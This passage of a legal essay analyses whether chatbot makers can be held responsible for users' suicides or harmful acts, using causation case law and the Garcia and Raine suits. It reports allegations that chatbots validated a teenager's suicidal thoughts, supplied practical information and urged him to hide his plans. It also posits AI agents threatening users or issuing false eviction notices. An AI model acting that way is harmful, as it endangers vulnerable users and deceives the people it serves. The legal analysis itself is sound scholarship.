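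"Unfettered" cannot mean free from all hardship, because hardly any serious decision would then qualify. Sharp's reasoning makes sense only if the test is who created the hardship and whether they did so wrongfully. Even then, it stretches the meaning of "free". Academic critics, whose arguments the Court of Appeal set out in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), say that *Wallace* departed from *Kennedy* and failed to respect the victim's autonomy. The questions Sharp drafted for a new jury give the critics some support. Jurors were to consider whether the attack was a significant and operating cause of death, and whether such a death was foreseeable and within the range of responses to be expected from a victim in that situation. Sharp did not ask them directly whether Van Dongen had chosen freely.

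In May 2018 the new jury acquitted Wallace of both murder and manslaughter, but convicted her of throwing the acid with intent. She received a life sentence. English juries give no reasons, but manslaughter would have required little beyond the attack itself and proof that it caused the death, so the jurors were probably not sure about causation. The appeal decision established that a jury may find the chain of causation unbroken by such a choice, but, as the verdict suggests, a jury does not have to.

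A claimant could compare a chatbot user with Van Dongen only if the company's product helped create the situation in which the user made the choice. Sharp stressed that no earlier suicidal tendency complicated the link between the attack and the death. In the encouraged suicide, the user is already in distress when the conversation begins, and the company will say that it did not cause that distress. The comparison is stronger if months of conversation caused the distress or made it much worse. The claimant would have to prove this from the messages and the evidence of people who knew the user.

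### When a choice is not free

*Pressure* most clearly makes a choice unfree when it takes the form of a threat. Judges also treat reasonable self-defence and acts done under a legal duty as unfree. In *R v Pagett* (1983), a man held a 16-year-old girl in front of him as a shield and fired at armed police, who fired back and killed her. The officers' decision to shoot did not relieve him of responsibility for her death.

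A chatbot can generate a threat, and an AI agent with access to a user's email might be able to carry one out. A user who pays money because an agent has threatened to send private photographs to an employer is not acting freely. The tenant who receives the false notice may be under similar pressure if it threatens removal that night. But a chatbot that urges a user to do something, however insistently, is still, in Williams's view, giving reasons. On this approach, persuasion becomes coercion when the user has grounds to fear what will follow a refusal. If nothing will happen when the user closes the app, the messages are hard to call coercive.

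Sustained abuse may be different. *R v Dhaliwal* (2006) concerned a woman who took her own life after years of abuse by her husband. Cherkassky reports that the Court of Appeal thought violence against a vulnerable person could arguably support a manslaughter conviction if it was a material cause of that person's suicide. The prosecution still failed, because psychological harm that fell short of a recognised psychiatric illness did not count as bodily harm. The court's remark about causation concerned physical violence, so it gives limited help to someone harmed by words on a screen.

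*False belief* is the condition a chatbot can most obviously produce, because chatbots sometimes state falsehoods that users believe. It is hard to say which facts a person must know to make an informed choice. English courts recently spent years on that question in the case of Benjamin Field.

Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher aged 69, died in October 2015, probably from the combined effect of whisky and a prescribed sedative. The prosecution alleged that Field, whom Farquhar believed to be a loving partner, had given him drink or drugs, or smothered him, in order to inherit from him. The trial judge told the jury that giving Farquhar the whisky could be a cause of death unless Farquhar knew that Field intended it to kill him. The jury convicted Field of murder in 2019, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2021, reasoning that Farquhar had not appreciated the danger because he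 thought he was drinking with someone who would look after him.

In April, a different panel of the Court of Appeal (2026) rejected that reasoning. It held that Field's secret intention "did not change the act", and that Farquhar's decision to drink could still be free, deliberate and informed because he knew he was drinking whisky. The court also found other faults in the directions, quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial. Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case* reports that the justices unanimously dismissed the prosecution's appeal and held that the judge had misdirected the jury on whether Farquhar's decision broke the chain of causation. According to Maskery's *Benjamin Field to face retrial for murder of Peter Farquhar*, Field will face a new trial, so the allegation that he killed Farquhar remains unproved.

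Companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, raise a similar problem because a user may act on a chatbot's suggestions in the belief that it cares about them. If a person can make an informed choice to drink without knowing that their human companion wants them dead, a user can probably make an informed choice while wrongly believing in a chatbot's affection, because they still understand what they are doing.

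The argument at Field's first appeal also included a contrasting example. Someone encourages a weak swimmer to enter deep water and falsely promises to help if there is trouble. Field's own barrister accepted that this person could be criminally liable if the swimmer drowned, because the false promise made the swim more dangerous than the swimmer knew. A chatbot could create the same kind of mistake by falsely telling a user that it had called an ambulance or that a nurse was monitoring the conversation. A user who took a risk because of that message would be mistaken about the danger itself. The user in the wrong-dose example makes the same kind of mistake, since they know they are taking medicine but not that the amount will injure them.

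In the encouraged suicide, the user knows what the act will do. The chatbot may have said untrue things about the user's worth or future, but those falsehoods concern the reasons for acting. At Field's trial, the judge said in a ruling on another charge that deception could turn encouragement of suicide into murder only if it concerned "the nature of the act encouraged". A claimant could go beyond the criminal authorities and argue that civil courts should take a broader view, because lies about reasons can also ruin a person's judgment.

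*Dependence* can mean addiction or emotional reliance. In Field's 2026 appeal, the Court of Appeal noted that Farquhar liked malt whisky but was not an alcoholic, and so had no addiction that might have made him less able to decide freely. The remark implies that addiction could matter in another case, but does not specify how severe it must be.

Heavy use of a chatbot would not by itself show that a user had lost the power to decide, since people also rely on priests, spouses and doctors without losing it. Better evidence would be that the user had tried to stop and could not, had given up other sources of advice, or had done things at the chatbot's suggestion that they had firmly refused to do before. Under the civil doctrine of undue influence, judges can already set aside a gift that one person obtained by abusing another's trust, even if there was no threat. That doctrine concerns property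 and contracts rather than injuries, but a claimant could use it to argue that a calm, deliberate decision may still not be free. On that argument, the chatbot's influence would no longer count as mere persuasion once the user could not treat its replies as one opinion among several.

*Youth* is a fact about the user that a conversation cannot create. Lord Bingham gave no age below which a choice stops counting as free and informed. A child of eight who follows a chatbot's dare has not made a free and informed decision in any useful sense, whereas a 17-year-old may understand some risks as well as an adult. The sensible approach is to ask whether the particular young person could understand and resist the particular suggestion. Flattery or repetition that would be ordinary persuasion for an adult might therefore make a child's choice unfree. Whether the company should have checked the user's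 age goes to breach rather than causation.

Mental disorder does not automatically make a person's choices unfree. In *R v Rebelo*, a man sold a toxic slimming product over the internet, and Eloise Parry, a young woman with an eating disorder, died after taking it. The first jury convicted him of gross negligence manslaughter, which is killing by extremely serious carelessness. The trial judge had asked the jurors whether Parry lacked capacity or was vulnerable and unable to exercise her free will. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Distinguishing capacity and autonomy* explains that the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the direction on causation was defective. Having capacity, in the sense doctors use when a patient refuses treatment, is different from making a free, deliberate and informed choice. A person may be able to understand and weigh information and still be acting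 under a compulsion.

A second jury convicted Rebelo again. He argued in *R. v Rebelo (Bernard)* (2021) that even if Parry's decision was not fully free, the jury should have considered whether it was enough "to eclipse" his negligence, but the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal. Rebelo is a closer parallel to an AI company than Kennedy, who was in the same room as Bosque. Rebelo sold a dangerous product at a distance to customers he did not know, and a customer's disorder helped to keep the chain of causation intact.

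The user in the deluded attack may likewise have a disorder that prevents them from seeing the world accurately. A court would need expert medical evidence to decide whether a chatbot can produce such a disorder or only reinforce an existing one. That evidence may be hard to obtain after a death. At Wallace's trial, prosecutors wanted to call a psychiatrist who had never examined Van Dongen and did not have his Belgian medical records. The judge excluded the psychiatrist's evidence, and Sharp upheld her decision. A psychiatrist who reads thousands of a user's messages has more information, but a company's lawyers would still object that the expert never met the user. A user whose disorder prevents them from testing what the chatbot tells them has more than an ordinary difference of opinion, though the company may not have known about the disorder.

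### Encouragement as a separate wrong

If people who encourage a crime do not cause it, courts need another way to punish them. They use complicity, under which a person who intentionally helps or encourages a crime is guilty along with the person who commits it. Williams summed up the distinction as "Principals cause, accomplices encourage (or otherwise influence) or help." If judges treated the person who encourages a killing as its cause, that person would be a killer too, and complicity would have no purpose. Williams thought this an unanswerable reason for keeping the rule that a free choice breaks the chain of causation.

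A person can be liable as an accomplice only if the main actor commits a crime. Injecting heroin was not itself an offence in England, so Kennedy had no crime to assist when Bosque injected himself. *Causing trouble* points out that the result could be different in countries where using the drug is illegal, because the supplier would then be assisting an offence. The same problem arose in Field's case. If Farquhar caused his own death by drinking, he committed no crime, so nobody could be his accomplice.

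Suicide would fall into this gap as well, because it has not been a crime in England and Wales since 1961, but Parliament created a special offence to fill it. Under section 2 of the Suicide Act 1961, as amended, a person commits a crime by doing something capable of encouraging or assisting another person's suicide, if they intend it to have that effect. The maximum sentence is 14 years' imprisonment. The offence does not require anyone to die or even attempt suicide, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant's act caused anything.

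It also does not matter that the other person's wish was settled and freely formed. The High Court considered the case of a disabled man, known as Martin, who wanted help to end his life (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2012). Anyone who helped him would commit an offence under section 2, although his wife would probably not be prosecuted for helping him reach a clinic in Switzerland. The judges did not have to decide whether she would be causing his death.

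The obstacle to convicting an AI company is intention. A chatbot's reply may be capable of encouraging suicide, but the prosecution must also prove that someone intended this and that the law can attribute that person's intention to the company. A developer who carelessly trained a system to agree with its users did not intend any of them to die. The same difficulty would arise in prosecuting the company for complicity in the deluded attack. The criminal law avoids stretching causation by creating offences that depend on the encourager's intention, which most AI developers will not have had.

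### What changes in a claim for damages

Civil courts do not need to protect the line between principals and accomplices. A ruling that a careless company legally caused a user's injury does not make anyone guilty of murder or make a special offence redundant. Williams's main argument for applying the rule strictly therefore does not apply in civil cases. The Lords in *Kennedy* also accepted that the answer to a question of causation depends on context.

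Their example was *Environment Agency v Empress Car Co* (1998). An unknown person drained a company's diesel tank into a river, and the House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution. The stranger's act was deliberate, but the offence was meant to protect rivers and did not require proof of fault. The Lords therefore considered whether such interference was an ordinary fact of life or extraordinary. Cherkassky thinks they gave the wrong answer about the stranger, but that the same approach would have produced a more logical result in *Kennedy*. The method is useful in civil claims because a judge can ask what a safety duty is for before deciding whose acts relieve the person who broke it, as with the decorator and the unlocked house.

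An AI company can fairly reply that adults' choices deserve respect in civil courts too. Cherkassky cites *McTear v Imperial Tobacco* (2005), a Scottish claim over a smoker's death from lung cancer, as one of several cases in which judges expected people to bear the consequences of their own decisions. A chatbot might accurately warn a healthy adult that a mountain route is dangerous, but suggest it anyway because the user likes danger. If the user then falls, it is hard to see why the company should pay.

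However, a court can respect a claimant's choice without rejecting the whole claim. In *Badger v Ministry of Defence* (2005), a man exposed to asbestos at work died of lung cancer after years of smoking. The judge reduced the damages by a fifth because the man had kept smoking after he should have known the danger. A civil judge who applied the *Kennedy* rule unchanged could not reduce damages in this way whenever the claimant had chosen freely, and would have to reject the claim entirely.

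The choice of rule matters most in the case of the encouraged suicide. Section 2 has no civil equivalent in English law, so a bereaved family cannot claim damages for encouragement alone. If the user was an adult under no pressure, with no mental disorder and no false belief about the act, the family would lose under a strict application of *Kennedy*. To win, they would need to persuade the court that the company had a duty to protect the user from that very choice.

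## Suicide and self-injury before chatbots

A family can win without proving that the person did not freely choose to die, if the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide. Families have also relied on an illness that the defendant caused, and prosecutors on an injury that the defendant inflicted. American courts start from a rule against liability for suicide but allow exceptions for similar reasons.

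### Beliefs as well as bones

In May 1974 Robert Blaue went into the house of Jacolyn Woodhead, an 18-year-old Jehovah's Witness, and asked her for sex. She refused, and he stabbed her four times, piercing a lung. Hospital staff told her that she would die without a blood transfusion, but she refused it because of her faith, confirmed the refusal in writing and died. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Blaue* (1975), the prosecution accepted that a transfusion would have saved her and that her refusal was a cause of her death.

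Blaue appealed unsuccessfully against his manslaughter conviction, arguing that the jury should have been free to treat an unreasonable refusal as a break in the chain of causation. In a passage that Sharp quotes in *Wallace*, Lord Justice Lawton held that people who use violence must take "the whole man, not just the physical man", so Blaue could not complain that his victim's beliefs were unreasonable. Lawton thought the only question was what had killed her, and that it was the stab wound.

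The decision is hard to reconcile with the "daft" reaction rule in *Roberts*, because Lawton did not consider whether anyone could have expected Woodhead to refuse. Elvin considers three possible explanations. The first is that a victim's failure to accept treatment never breaks the chain of causation, whereas an unforeseeable act may. Elvin finds this unconvincing, because Lawton referred to taking victims as they are and did not distinguish acts from omissions. The second is that the decision protects religious convictions, and the third is that it protects moral convictions of any kind. Under either of these, *Roberts* could still govern victims who act for other reasons, since the passenger did not jump out of the car on principle.

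None of these readings fits a suicidal chatbot user well, because suicide is usually an act and despair is not a moral conviction. A family would do better to argue, under the rule about physical weakness, that depressive illness is a medical condition like brittle bones. The comparison is imperfect because a brittle bone breaks without its owner deciding anything, but an illness that distorts a person's decisions is still closer to a physical weakness than a religious belief is.

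### Wounds that may have healed

The defendant in *R v Dear* slashed a man's face with a knife because he believed the man had sexually assaulted Dear's young daughter. The man later died of bleeding from an artery that Dear had cut. The defence argued that the victim had wanted to die and had restarted the bleeding himself.

The trial judge told the jurors that Dear had still caused the death if the attack was the only reason for what the victim did. He added that if the victim might have taken his own life anyway, the attack might not be an operating and substantial cause. The Court of Appeal upheld the murder conviction. Lord Justice Rose reasoned that the victim had bled to death from the artery Dear cut, whether or not the victim had deliberately restarted the bleeding.

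J. C. Smith, whose commentary Sharp also quotes, accepted this reasoning if the original wounds were still a physical cause of death. But if they had effectively healed, what the man did to himself might have been enough to kill an uninjured person. The attack would then have given him a reason to die without physically contributing to his death. The judge's direction allowed the jury to convict even in that case, but Smith thought the jury should also have had to apply the range-of-responses test.

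This objection matters for chatbots because words cause no physical injury. A family could rely only on the part of the direction that Smith criticised, under which it is enough that the victim would not have died without the defendant's conduct and acted because of it. This test requires little more than factual causation. *Wallace* helps the family only a little, because Sharp stressed that Van Dongen was still suffering from his injuries when he died and contrasted him with a stabbing victim whose wounds had nearly healed.

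### Abuse without a diagnosis

Mrs Dhaliwal's suicide raised the question of what counts as an injury when most of the abuse is psychological. She kept a diary for the last five months of her life, and police and medical records documented earlier allegations of assault. Her husband hit her on the evening she died. One psychiatrist thought the "overwhelming primary cause" of her suicide was her husband's physical abuse, after many such episodes over a very long period.

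The Court of Appeal's judgment in *D, R v* (2006) records that the trial judge thought prosecutors could have argued that the husband's last assault on his wife played a significant part in her death. They instead argued that his treatment of her had caused psychological injury, that this injury was bodily harm, and that it had led to her death. Three experts who had never met her reviewed the evidence. One diagnosed a depressive disorder. The other two found that the abuse had affected her mind but could not identify a recognised psychiatric illness. Given this disagreement, the prosecution conceded that no jury could be sure she had been ill.

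The appeal judges refused to extend bodily harm to psychological injury short of a recognised psychiatric illness, partly because they feared that a looser definition would make the criminal law uncertain and leave juries to choose between conflicting medical opinions. They said the case would have gone to trial if the prosecution had relied only on the expert who diagnosed depression. In their view, a person can be guilty of manslaughter if their unlawful conduct causes a recognised psychiatric illness that leads to suicide, although the prosecution must still prove causation.

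That statement is wider than the court's better-known remark about physical violence. The judgment also discusses the earlier cases of *R v Ireland* and *R v Burstow*, in which the defendants caused psychiatric illness without touching their victims. Ireland did so by making repeated silent telephone calls. Acting from a distance therefore does not rule out a prosecution, but the conduct still has to be a crime. Cherkassky objects that the unlawful act in *Dhaliwal* was so minor that courts could hardly apply the ordinary principles of causation to it. The same difficulty would arise if prosecutors based a manslaughter case on one message in a long conversation.

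A civil judge could have reached a different conclusion on the same medical evidence. The judge would have had to decide only whether illness was more likely than not, and could have preferred the psychiatrist who diagnosed it. But English civil courts also distinguish illness from ordinary distress when a claimant seeks damages for psychiatric injury, so evidence that a chatbot made someone miserable would carry much less weight than a diagnosis.

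### A duty to prevent the death

Martin Lynch died by suicide in a London police cell. A doctor had examined him that day and told officers to watch him frequently because he was a suicide risk. They checked on him a few minutes before he died, but they had not taken a simple precaution that would have made the cell safer. *Wednesday Law Report* (O'Hanlon, 1999) traces the case, *Reeves v Commissioner of Police*, through three courts.

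The trial judge found that the police had been careless but that Lynch's deliberate act was the sole cause of his death. He also put Lynch's share of the responsibility at 100 per cent. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision by a majority and awarded £8,690. It reasoned that the police could not rely in their defence on the act they had a duty to prevent.

The House of Lords agreed that Lynch's act did not break the chain of causation. Lord Hoffmann accepted that the law very rarely requires anyone to protect "a person of full understanding" from himself. But where such a duty exists, he thought it self-contradictory to say that a breach cannot cause the harm because the victim inflicted the harm himself. The police had carelessly given Lynch an opportunity to kill himself, and Lynch had used it, so both had caused his death. The Lords halved the damages. Lord Hobhouse dissented because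 he thought a deliberate and voluntary suicide should defeat the claim.

*Reeves* shows how a person's choice can be free without relieving the defendant of liability. It also moves most of the dispute from causation to duty. The police had locked Lynch up and controlled his surroundings. A chatbot company controls the conversation but not the user's home, and users can close the app at any time. A court that followed *Reeves* would first have to decide whether the company had taken on any responsibility for the user's safety, perhaps by marketing the product as emotional support.

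The family would also have to prove that the precaution would have worked. *Risk assessment, the HTT and bed availability* (Mills, 2026) discusses a High Court claim by a young man who had seriously harmed himself. His records documented suicidal thoughts and earlier attempts, but the judge dismissed the claim in April 2026. Such a claimant must show that earlier or different action would probably have prevented the injury. If the complaint is that a chatbot should have ended a conversation or displayed a crisis line, the company can reply that the user would have ignored the number or opened a different app. That reply is much weaker if the chatbot encouraged the user, because the court then only has to consider what would have happened without the encouragement.

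### An illness the defendant caused

Thomas Corr suffered a severe head injury at work when machinery malfunctioned. He developed post-traumatic stress and then depression, and took his own life six years after the accident. His employer, IBC Vehicles, was liable for the accident but contested his widow's claim for the losses caused by his death. At the trial of *Corr v IBC Vehicles Ltd* in 2005, the company's lawyers argued that Corr had known exactly what he was doing.

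The trial judge rejected the widow's claim over the death, but she won in the Court of Appeal in *Corr v IBC Vehicles Ltd* (2006). The decisive question there was whether depression resulting from the injury had overwhelmed Corr's judgment and volition. The House of Lords dismissed the employer's appeal in 2008. Lord Bingham's speech, quoted in a summary of the case, described the suicide as "the response of a man suffering from a severely depressive illness", which the employer had caused, rather than a voluntary, informed decision by an adult of sound mind. Corr was not legally insane, but nor was he "fully responsible". Bingham therefore did not require proof that Corr had lost all understanding or control.

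Foreseeability was easier to establish than the employer had hoped. According to i-law's summary, defendants who should have foreseen some damage need not have foreseen its precise form to be liable. Depression was a foreseeable consequence of the accident. Some results of severe depression may be too unusual to predict, but the Lords did not consider suicide one of them. The employer could be liable without knowing that Corr was thinking about suicide or was unusually vulnerable.

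The judges disagreed about whether Corr shared the blame. Oliphant (2008), in *Corr v IBC [2008] UKHL 13* explains that Lord Scott would have reduced the damages by 20 per cent. Lords Mance and Neuberger thought a reduction was possible in principle but made none because the lower courts had not heard full argument on it. Lords Bingham and Walker would have refused a reduction in any event. Oliphant criticises Bingham for putting Corr's share of the blame at 0 per cent, since there was no blame to divide if Corr was not at fault.

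Neuberger would vary the reduction in damages with the victim's state of mind. There would be no reduction if an illness caused by the defendant had removed all real choice. The reduction might be half if the victim's autonomy was unimpaired, as the Lords assumed in *Reeves*, and many cases would lie in between. *PPX v Aulakh* (2019) was a claim over a patient's attempted suicide against a family doctor who had not caused the patient's depression. Mrs Justice Whipple found no liability but would otherwise have reduced damages by a quarter.

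*Corr* is probably the best English authority for the family of a user who was well before the conversations began. Suppose a chatbot's designers carelessly allowed it to draw a user into months of sleepless, isolating conversation, and the user developed severe depression and died by suicide. If psychiatric injury was a foreseeable result of that design, the family would not have to prove that the company could also have foreseen the suicide. The company would dispute the diagnosis and what caused the depression, since the start of an illness is much harder to date than a head injury at work.

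In Canada, the British Columbia Court of Appeal rejected a claim over a woman's suicide after a road collision in *Wright v Davidson* (1992), because she had made a conscious decision and the evidence did not show a disabling mental illness. The result is consistent with *Corr*, because an accident that leaves someone unhappy but not ill does not take away their responsibility for what they do next.

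### The American rule against liability

American courts traditionally treat suicide as a superseding cause, so a careless defendant is not liable for it. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a man was injured in a train collision, became mentally disturbed and took his own life eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that his own act was the proximate cause of his death and that neither his insanity nor his suicide was a natural and probable result of a collision. *Corr* had the opposite result on closely similar facts.

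Later courts kept the rule and added exceptions. The California Court of Appeal explained one in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A careless defendant may be liable if the carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide, but not if the victim understood what suicide meant and could have refrained. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) has a similar rule for people whose insanity prevents them from understanding the act or resisting the impulse.

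Read strictly, this exception is narrower than *Corr*, because a depressed person may plan carefully and still be very ill. New York's highest court addressed that problem in *Fuller v. Preis* (1974), which concerned a surgeon who had seizures after a car accident and later took his own life. The court held that an irresistible impulse need not be sudden, so a jury could find that someone who had prepared for death was still unable to resist the impulse. A long written record of a chatbot user's planning would not necessarily defeat a claim over the user's death.

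Another exception depends on *custody or a special relationship*. In *McLaughlin v. Sullivan* (1983), the New Hampshire Supreme Court identified two groups that may have a duty to prevent suicide: institutions with physical control over a person, such as jails and hospitals, and mental health professionals with the expertise to detect the danger and the power to act on it. The defendant, a lawyer whose client had died by suicide in jail, belonged to neither group.

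Courts have since disagreed about whether people who give advice but have no custody have a duty to act to prevent suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), parents sued a church whose pastors had counselled their suicidal adult son. The California Supreme Court refused to require counsellors who are not therapists to refer suicidal people to professionals, partly because it feared that liability would discourage counselling. In *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991), classmates had told school counsellors that a 13-year-old girl was talking about suicide. She denied it, and the counsellors did not tell her parents. Maryland's highest court held that school counsellors who learn of a pupil's suicidal intent must use reasonable means to try to prevent the suicide.

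In *Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2018), the highest court in Massachusetts recognised a limited duty for universities when they actually know that a student has recently attempted suicide or has stated a plan or intention to do so. General knowledge that a student is depressed or has suicidal thoughts is not enough. The family lost because MIT lacked the required knowledge.

A companion chatbot used by an adult resembles the pastors in *Nally*, since the user confides in it without being in anyone's custody. But the fear of discouraging volunteers is a weaker reason to reject a duty when the defendant is a company selling a product. If the user is a child who has described a plan, *Eisel* is the closer comparison. All these cases concerned a failure to help, whereas a family may complain that the chatbot made the user worse. The family may not need a special relationship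 for that claim, because a company that supplies a dangerous product already has duties towards its users.

*Tate* itself concerned a third exception, for *intentionally caused distress*. A family alleged that the defendants had deliberately threatened and humiliated a man, who then took his own life. The court held that defendants who intentionally cause serious mental distress can be liable for a suicide if the distress was a substantial factor in causing it. The victim need not have been insane or have acted on an irresistible impulse. The court was willing to hold defendants liable for more distant consequences when they intended harm than when they were merely careless.

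The Indiana Supreme Court took a similar approach to physical attacks in *Kimberlin v. DeLong* (1994), where a man badly injured by a bomb took his own life more than four years later. But in *Turcios v. DeBruler Co.* (2015), the Illinois Supreme Court required more from a family whose claim was based on intentionally caused distress. A landlord had allegedly tried to force a couple and their children out of their flat and had begun demolishing the building while they still lived there. The father died by suicide. The court held that the family had to allege facts showing that suicide was a likely result of the landlord's conduct, and that they had not done so.

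Under *Turcios*, if an AI agent's baseless eviction notice led a tenant to suicide, the tenant's family would face a serious obstacle in Illinois even if they could prove that the landlord meant to frighten the tenant. Without that intention, they would have to fit the claim into another exception. The families in *Garcia* and *Raine*, two suits over chatbot users' deaths, must also address the traditional rule.

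### Words alone in Massachusetts

*Commonwealth v. Carter* is the leading American decision holding a person criminally responsible for another's suicide because of what she said. Michelle Carter was 17 and Conrad Roy was 18 when he died in July 2014. They had conducted their relationship mostly through messages and phone calls. She knew that he had depression and had attempted suicide before, and in the days before his death she repeatedly pressed him to carry out a plan to end his life. On the day he died, he began an attempt and then stopped. Carter, who was miles away, told him by phone to resume it. He did, and she did not call anyone for help.

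Massachusetts had no offence of encouraging suicide, so prosecutors charged Michelle Carter with involuntary manslaughter and had to prove that she had caused Conrad Roy's death. In 2016 the state's Supreme Judicial Court allowed the charge to go to trial, holding that words can be enough if they overwhelm a vulnerable person's will to live. The court relied on her sustained pressure, her knowledge of Roy's condition and her influence over him when he hesitated. It treated her as virtually present although she was elsewhere. It also distinguished her conduct from comforting or supporting a mature adult who has already decided to die.

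The trial judge, sitting without a jury, convicted her in 2017 on a narrower basis. He found that Roy broke the "chain of self-causation" when he stopped the attempt, and that Carter caused his death by telling him to resume. He did not find that her earlier messages had caused it. He also found that she had a duty to take reasonable steps to get Roy out of the danger she had put him in. The Supreme Judicial Court upheld the conviction in 2019. It held that the evidence supported a finding that she had overpowered Roy's will, and it rejected her argument that her words were constitutionally protected speech.

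The decision contradicts Glanville Williams's view that persuasion only gives people reasons. But the Massachusetts judges relied on coercion of a person whose weakness the defendant knew, and did not hold that all encouragement causes suicide. The trial judge did not treat the weeks of encouragement before Roy changed his mind as a cause of his death. A family relying on *Carter* would want to identify a similar point in the conversation, when the user drew back and the chatbot urged them to continue. A chatbot that only agreed with everything the user wrote would be a much weaker parallel.

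Involuntary manslaughter in Massachusetts requires wanton or reckless conduct but not an intention to kill, so the obstacle under England's Suicide Act would not arise in the same form. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the company was reckless, and Carter was a person who knew what she was saying to one particular boy. Other states may be less willing to punish words. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the state's bans on encouraging and advising suicide because they restricted too much speech, but upheld the ban on assisting it.

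### What decided the cases

*Prior vulnerability* can help the defendant on causation, because a person who was already suicidal might have died anyway. But it can help the family if the defendant knew about it, as the police did in *Reeves* and Carter did with Roy. Vulnerability alone does not defeat a claim. In *Lisle v Brice & Anor* (2001), a man developed a depressive illness after a car crash and died by suicide three years later. He was predisposed to depression and had other sources of stress, but the Queensland Court of Appeal still rejected the appeal by the driver and the insurer.

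An illness caused by the defendant helps a family's claim more than any other fact, at least in England. It explains why the choice was not fully the victim's own, and it makes a reduction in damages less likely. The widow in *Corr* recovered full damages, whereas Lynch's family recovered half. In the encouraged suicide, medical records from before the first conversation may matter as much as the messages, because the family needs evidence of a new or worsened illness, not only distress.

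If the defendant did not cause an illness, the family usually has to show that the defendant had *a duty to guard against the act*. Courts have found such a duty where the defendant had custody of the victim, had professional responsibility for them or had created the danger. The last ground suits a chatbot best, because a company whose product has pushed a user towards suicide has helped create the danger, unlike a stranger who fails to help. The company can at least make the product stop. It is harder to tell from these cases how much more it must do, such as alerting a parent or the emergency services.

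*Knowledge of danger* matters most when the defendant is accused of failing to act. IBC Vehicles' liability did not depend on a warning about Corr's state of mind, because the company had caused his illness. The duties in *Eisel* and *Nguyen*, however, depend on what the school or university knew, which in both cases meant what particular people had been told. A user may describe a plan to a chatbot in detail in a message that no employee reads. A court would then have to decide whether the company knows what only its software has processed, or whether it is enough that the company could have built the system to detect such messages and pass them on.

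## The causation dispute in the chatbot suicide suits

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company makes Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead but did not decide whether the app had caused his death. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided causation in any chatbot suicide suit, so the best sources on the dispute are the two sides' filings.

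### What the Garcia order decided

Garcia alleged that her son became addicted to the app within a couple of months of downloading it in April 2023. He spent more time alone, left the school basketball team and did worse in class. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. He found it five days later, exchanged a few messages with a chatbot character he had said he loved, and died by suicide moments later.

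In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to assume that the alleged facts were true. The defendants had asked her to dismiss the suit before anyone had produced evidence, so she considered only whether those facts made each claim plausible.

The defendants argued that they owed Setzer no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Garcia conceded that they did not have physical custody of him, and Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for treating control of an app as a substitute for custody. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others, if they can control that risk. Garcia had alleged in detail that the defendants knew the risks before they released the app. Those allegations were enough to support a duty, so she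 did not need the exceptions that cover jails, hospitals and therapists.

Conway expressly addressed proximate cause only in the failure-to-warn claim. Under Florida law, claimants lose such a claim if they did not read the warning on the product or already knew of the danger. The defendants objected that Garcia had not alleged that she habitually read warnings or monitored her son's technology. Conway knew of no authority that required such an allegation. She found it sufficient that Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of the danger.

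On the design claims, Conway wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She was explaining why the app could count as a product, not whether the conversations caused the death, and she did not discuss superseding cause. In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury will hear the evidence in Garcia's case.

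### The Raine family's theory

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, drafted by the law firm Edelson PC, attributes his death to the design of GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT.

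Adam's parents allege that GPT-4o remembered personal details, imitated human empathy and agreed with users too readily, so Adam came to depend on it and withdrew from his family. They say its replies then validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him practical information, which he used. They also say OpenAI's software detected the danger but never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. They call the design defects and the lack of warnings each a "substantial factor" in his death, and argue that warnings would have let them monitor or stop his use.

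These allegations require different proof. The family needs evidence about Adam's state of mind over several months to show that the conversations made him suicidal, or much more so, and evidence about a few hours to show that the last conversations led him to act that night. They do not have to prove that he would never have died by suicide, because a defendant who hastens a death has still caused it. A shorter life expectancy may reduce the damages, however. The claim about warnings depends largely on what his parents would have done, and they can testify to that.

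In one alleged exchange, Adam wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plans and try to stop him, and ChatGPT urged him to keep them hidden. If the jury accepts that account, it has evidence that he was still undecided and that a different reply might have led his family to intervene. The exchange is also the closest parallel to *Commonwealth v. Carter*, where the judge based the conviction on the moment when Conrad Roy drew back from his suicide attempt.

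### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. Its lawyers said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that it directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. They also said he broke the terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT under the age of 18 without a parent's consent, using it for self-harm, or trying to get around its safeguards. They argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

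*Earlier risk factors* bear on factual cause. If Adam was suicidal before the first conversation, the family can hardly claim that ChatGPT made him suicidal. But many people have suicidal thoughts for years and never act on them, so a long history does not by itself show that he would have died in April 2025 anyway. The family can still argue that the conversations made an existing condition worse.

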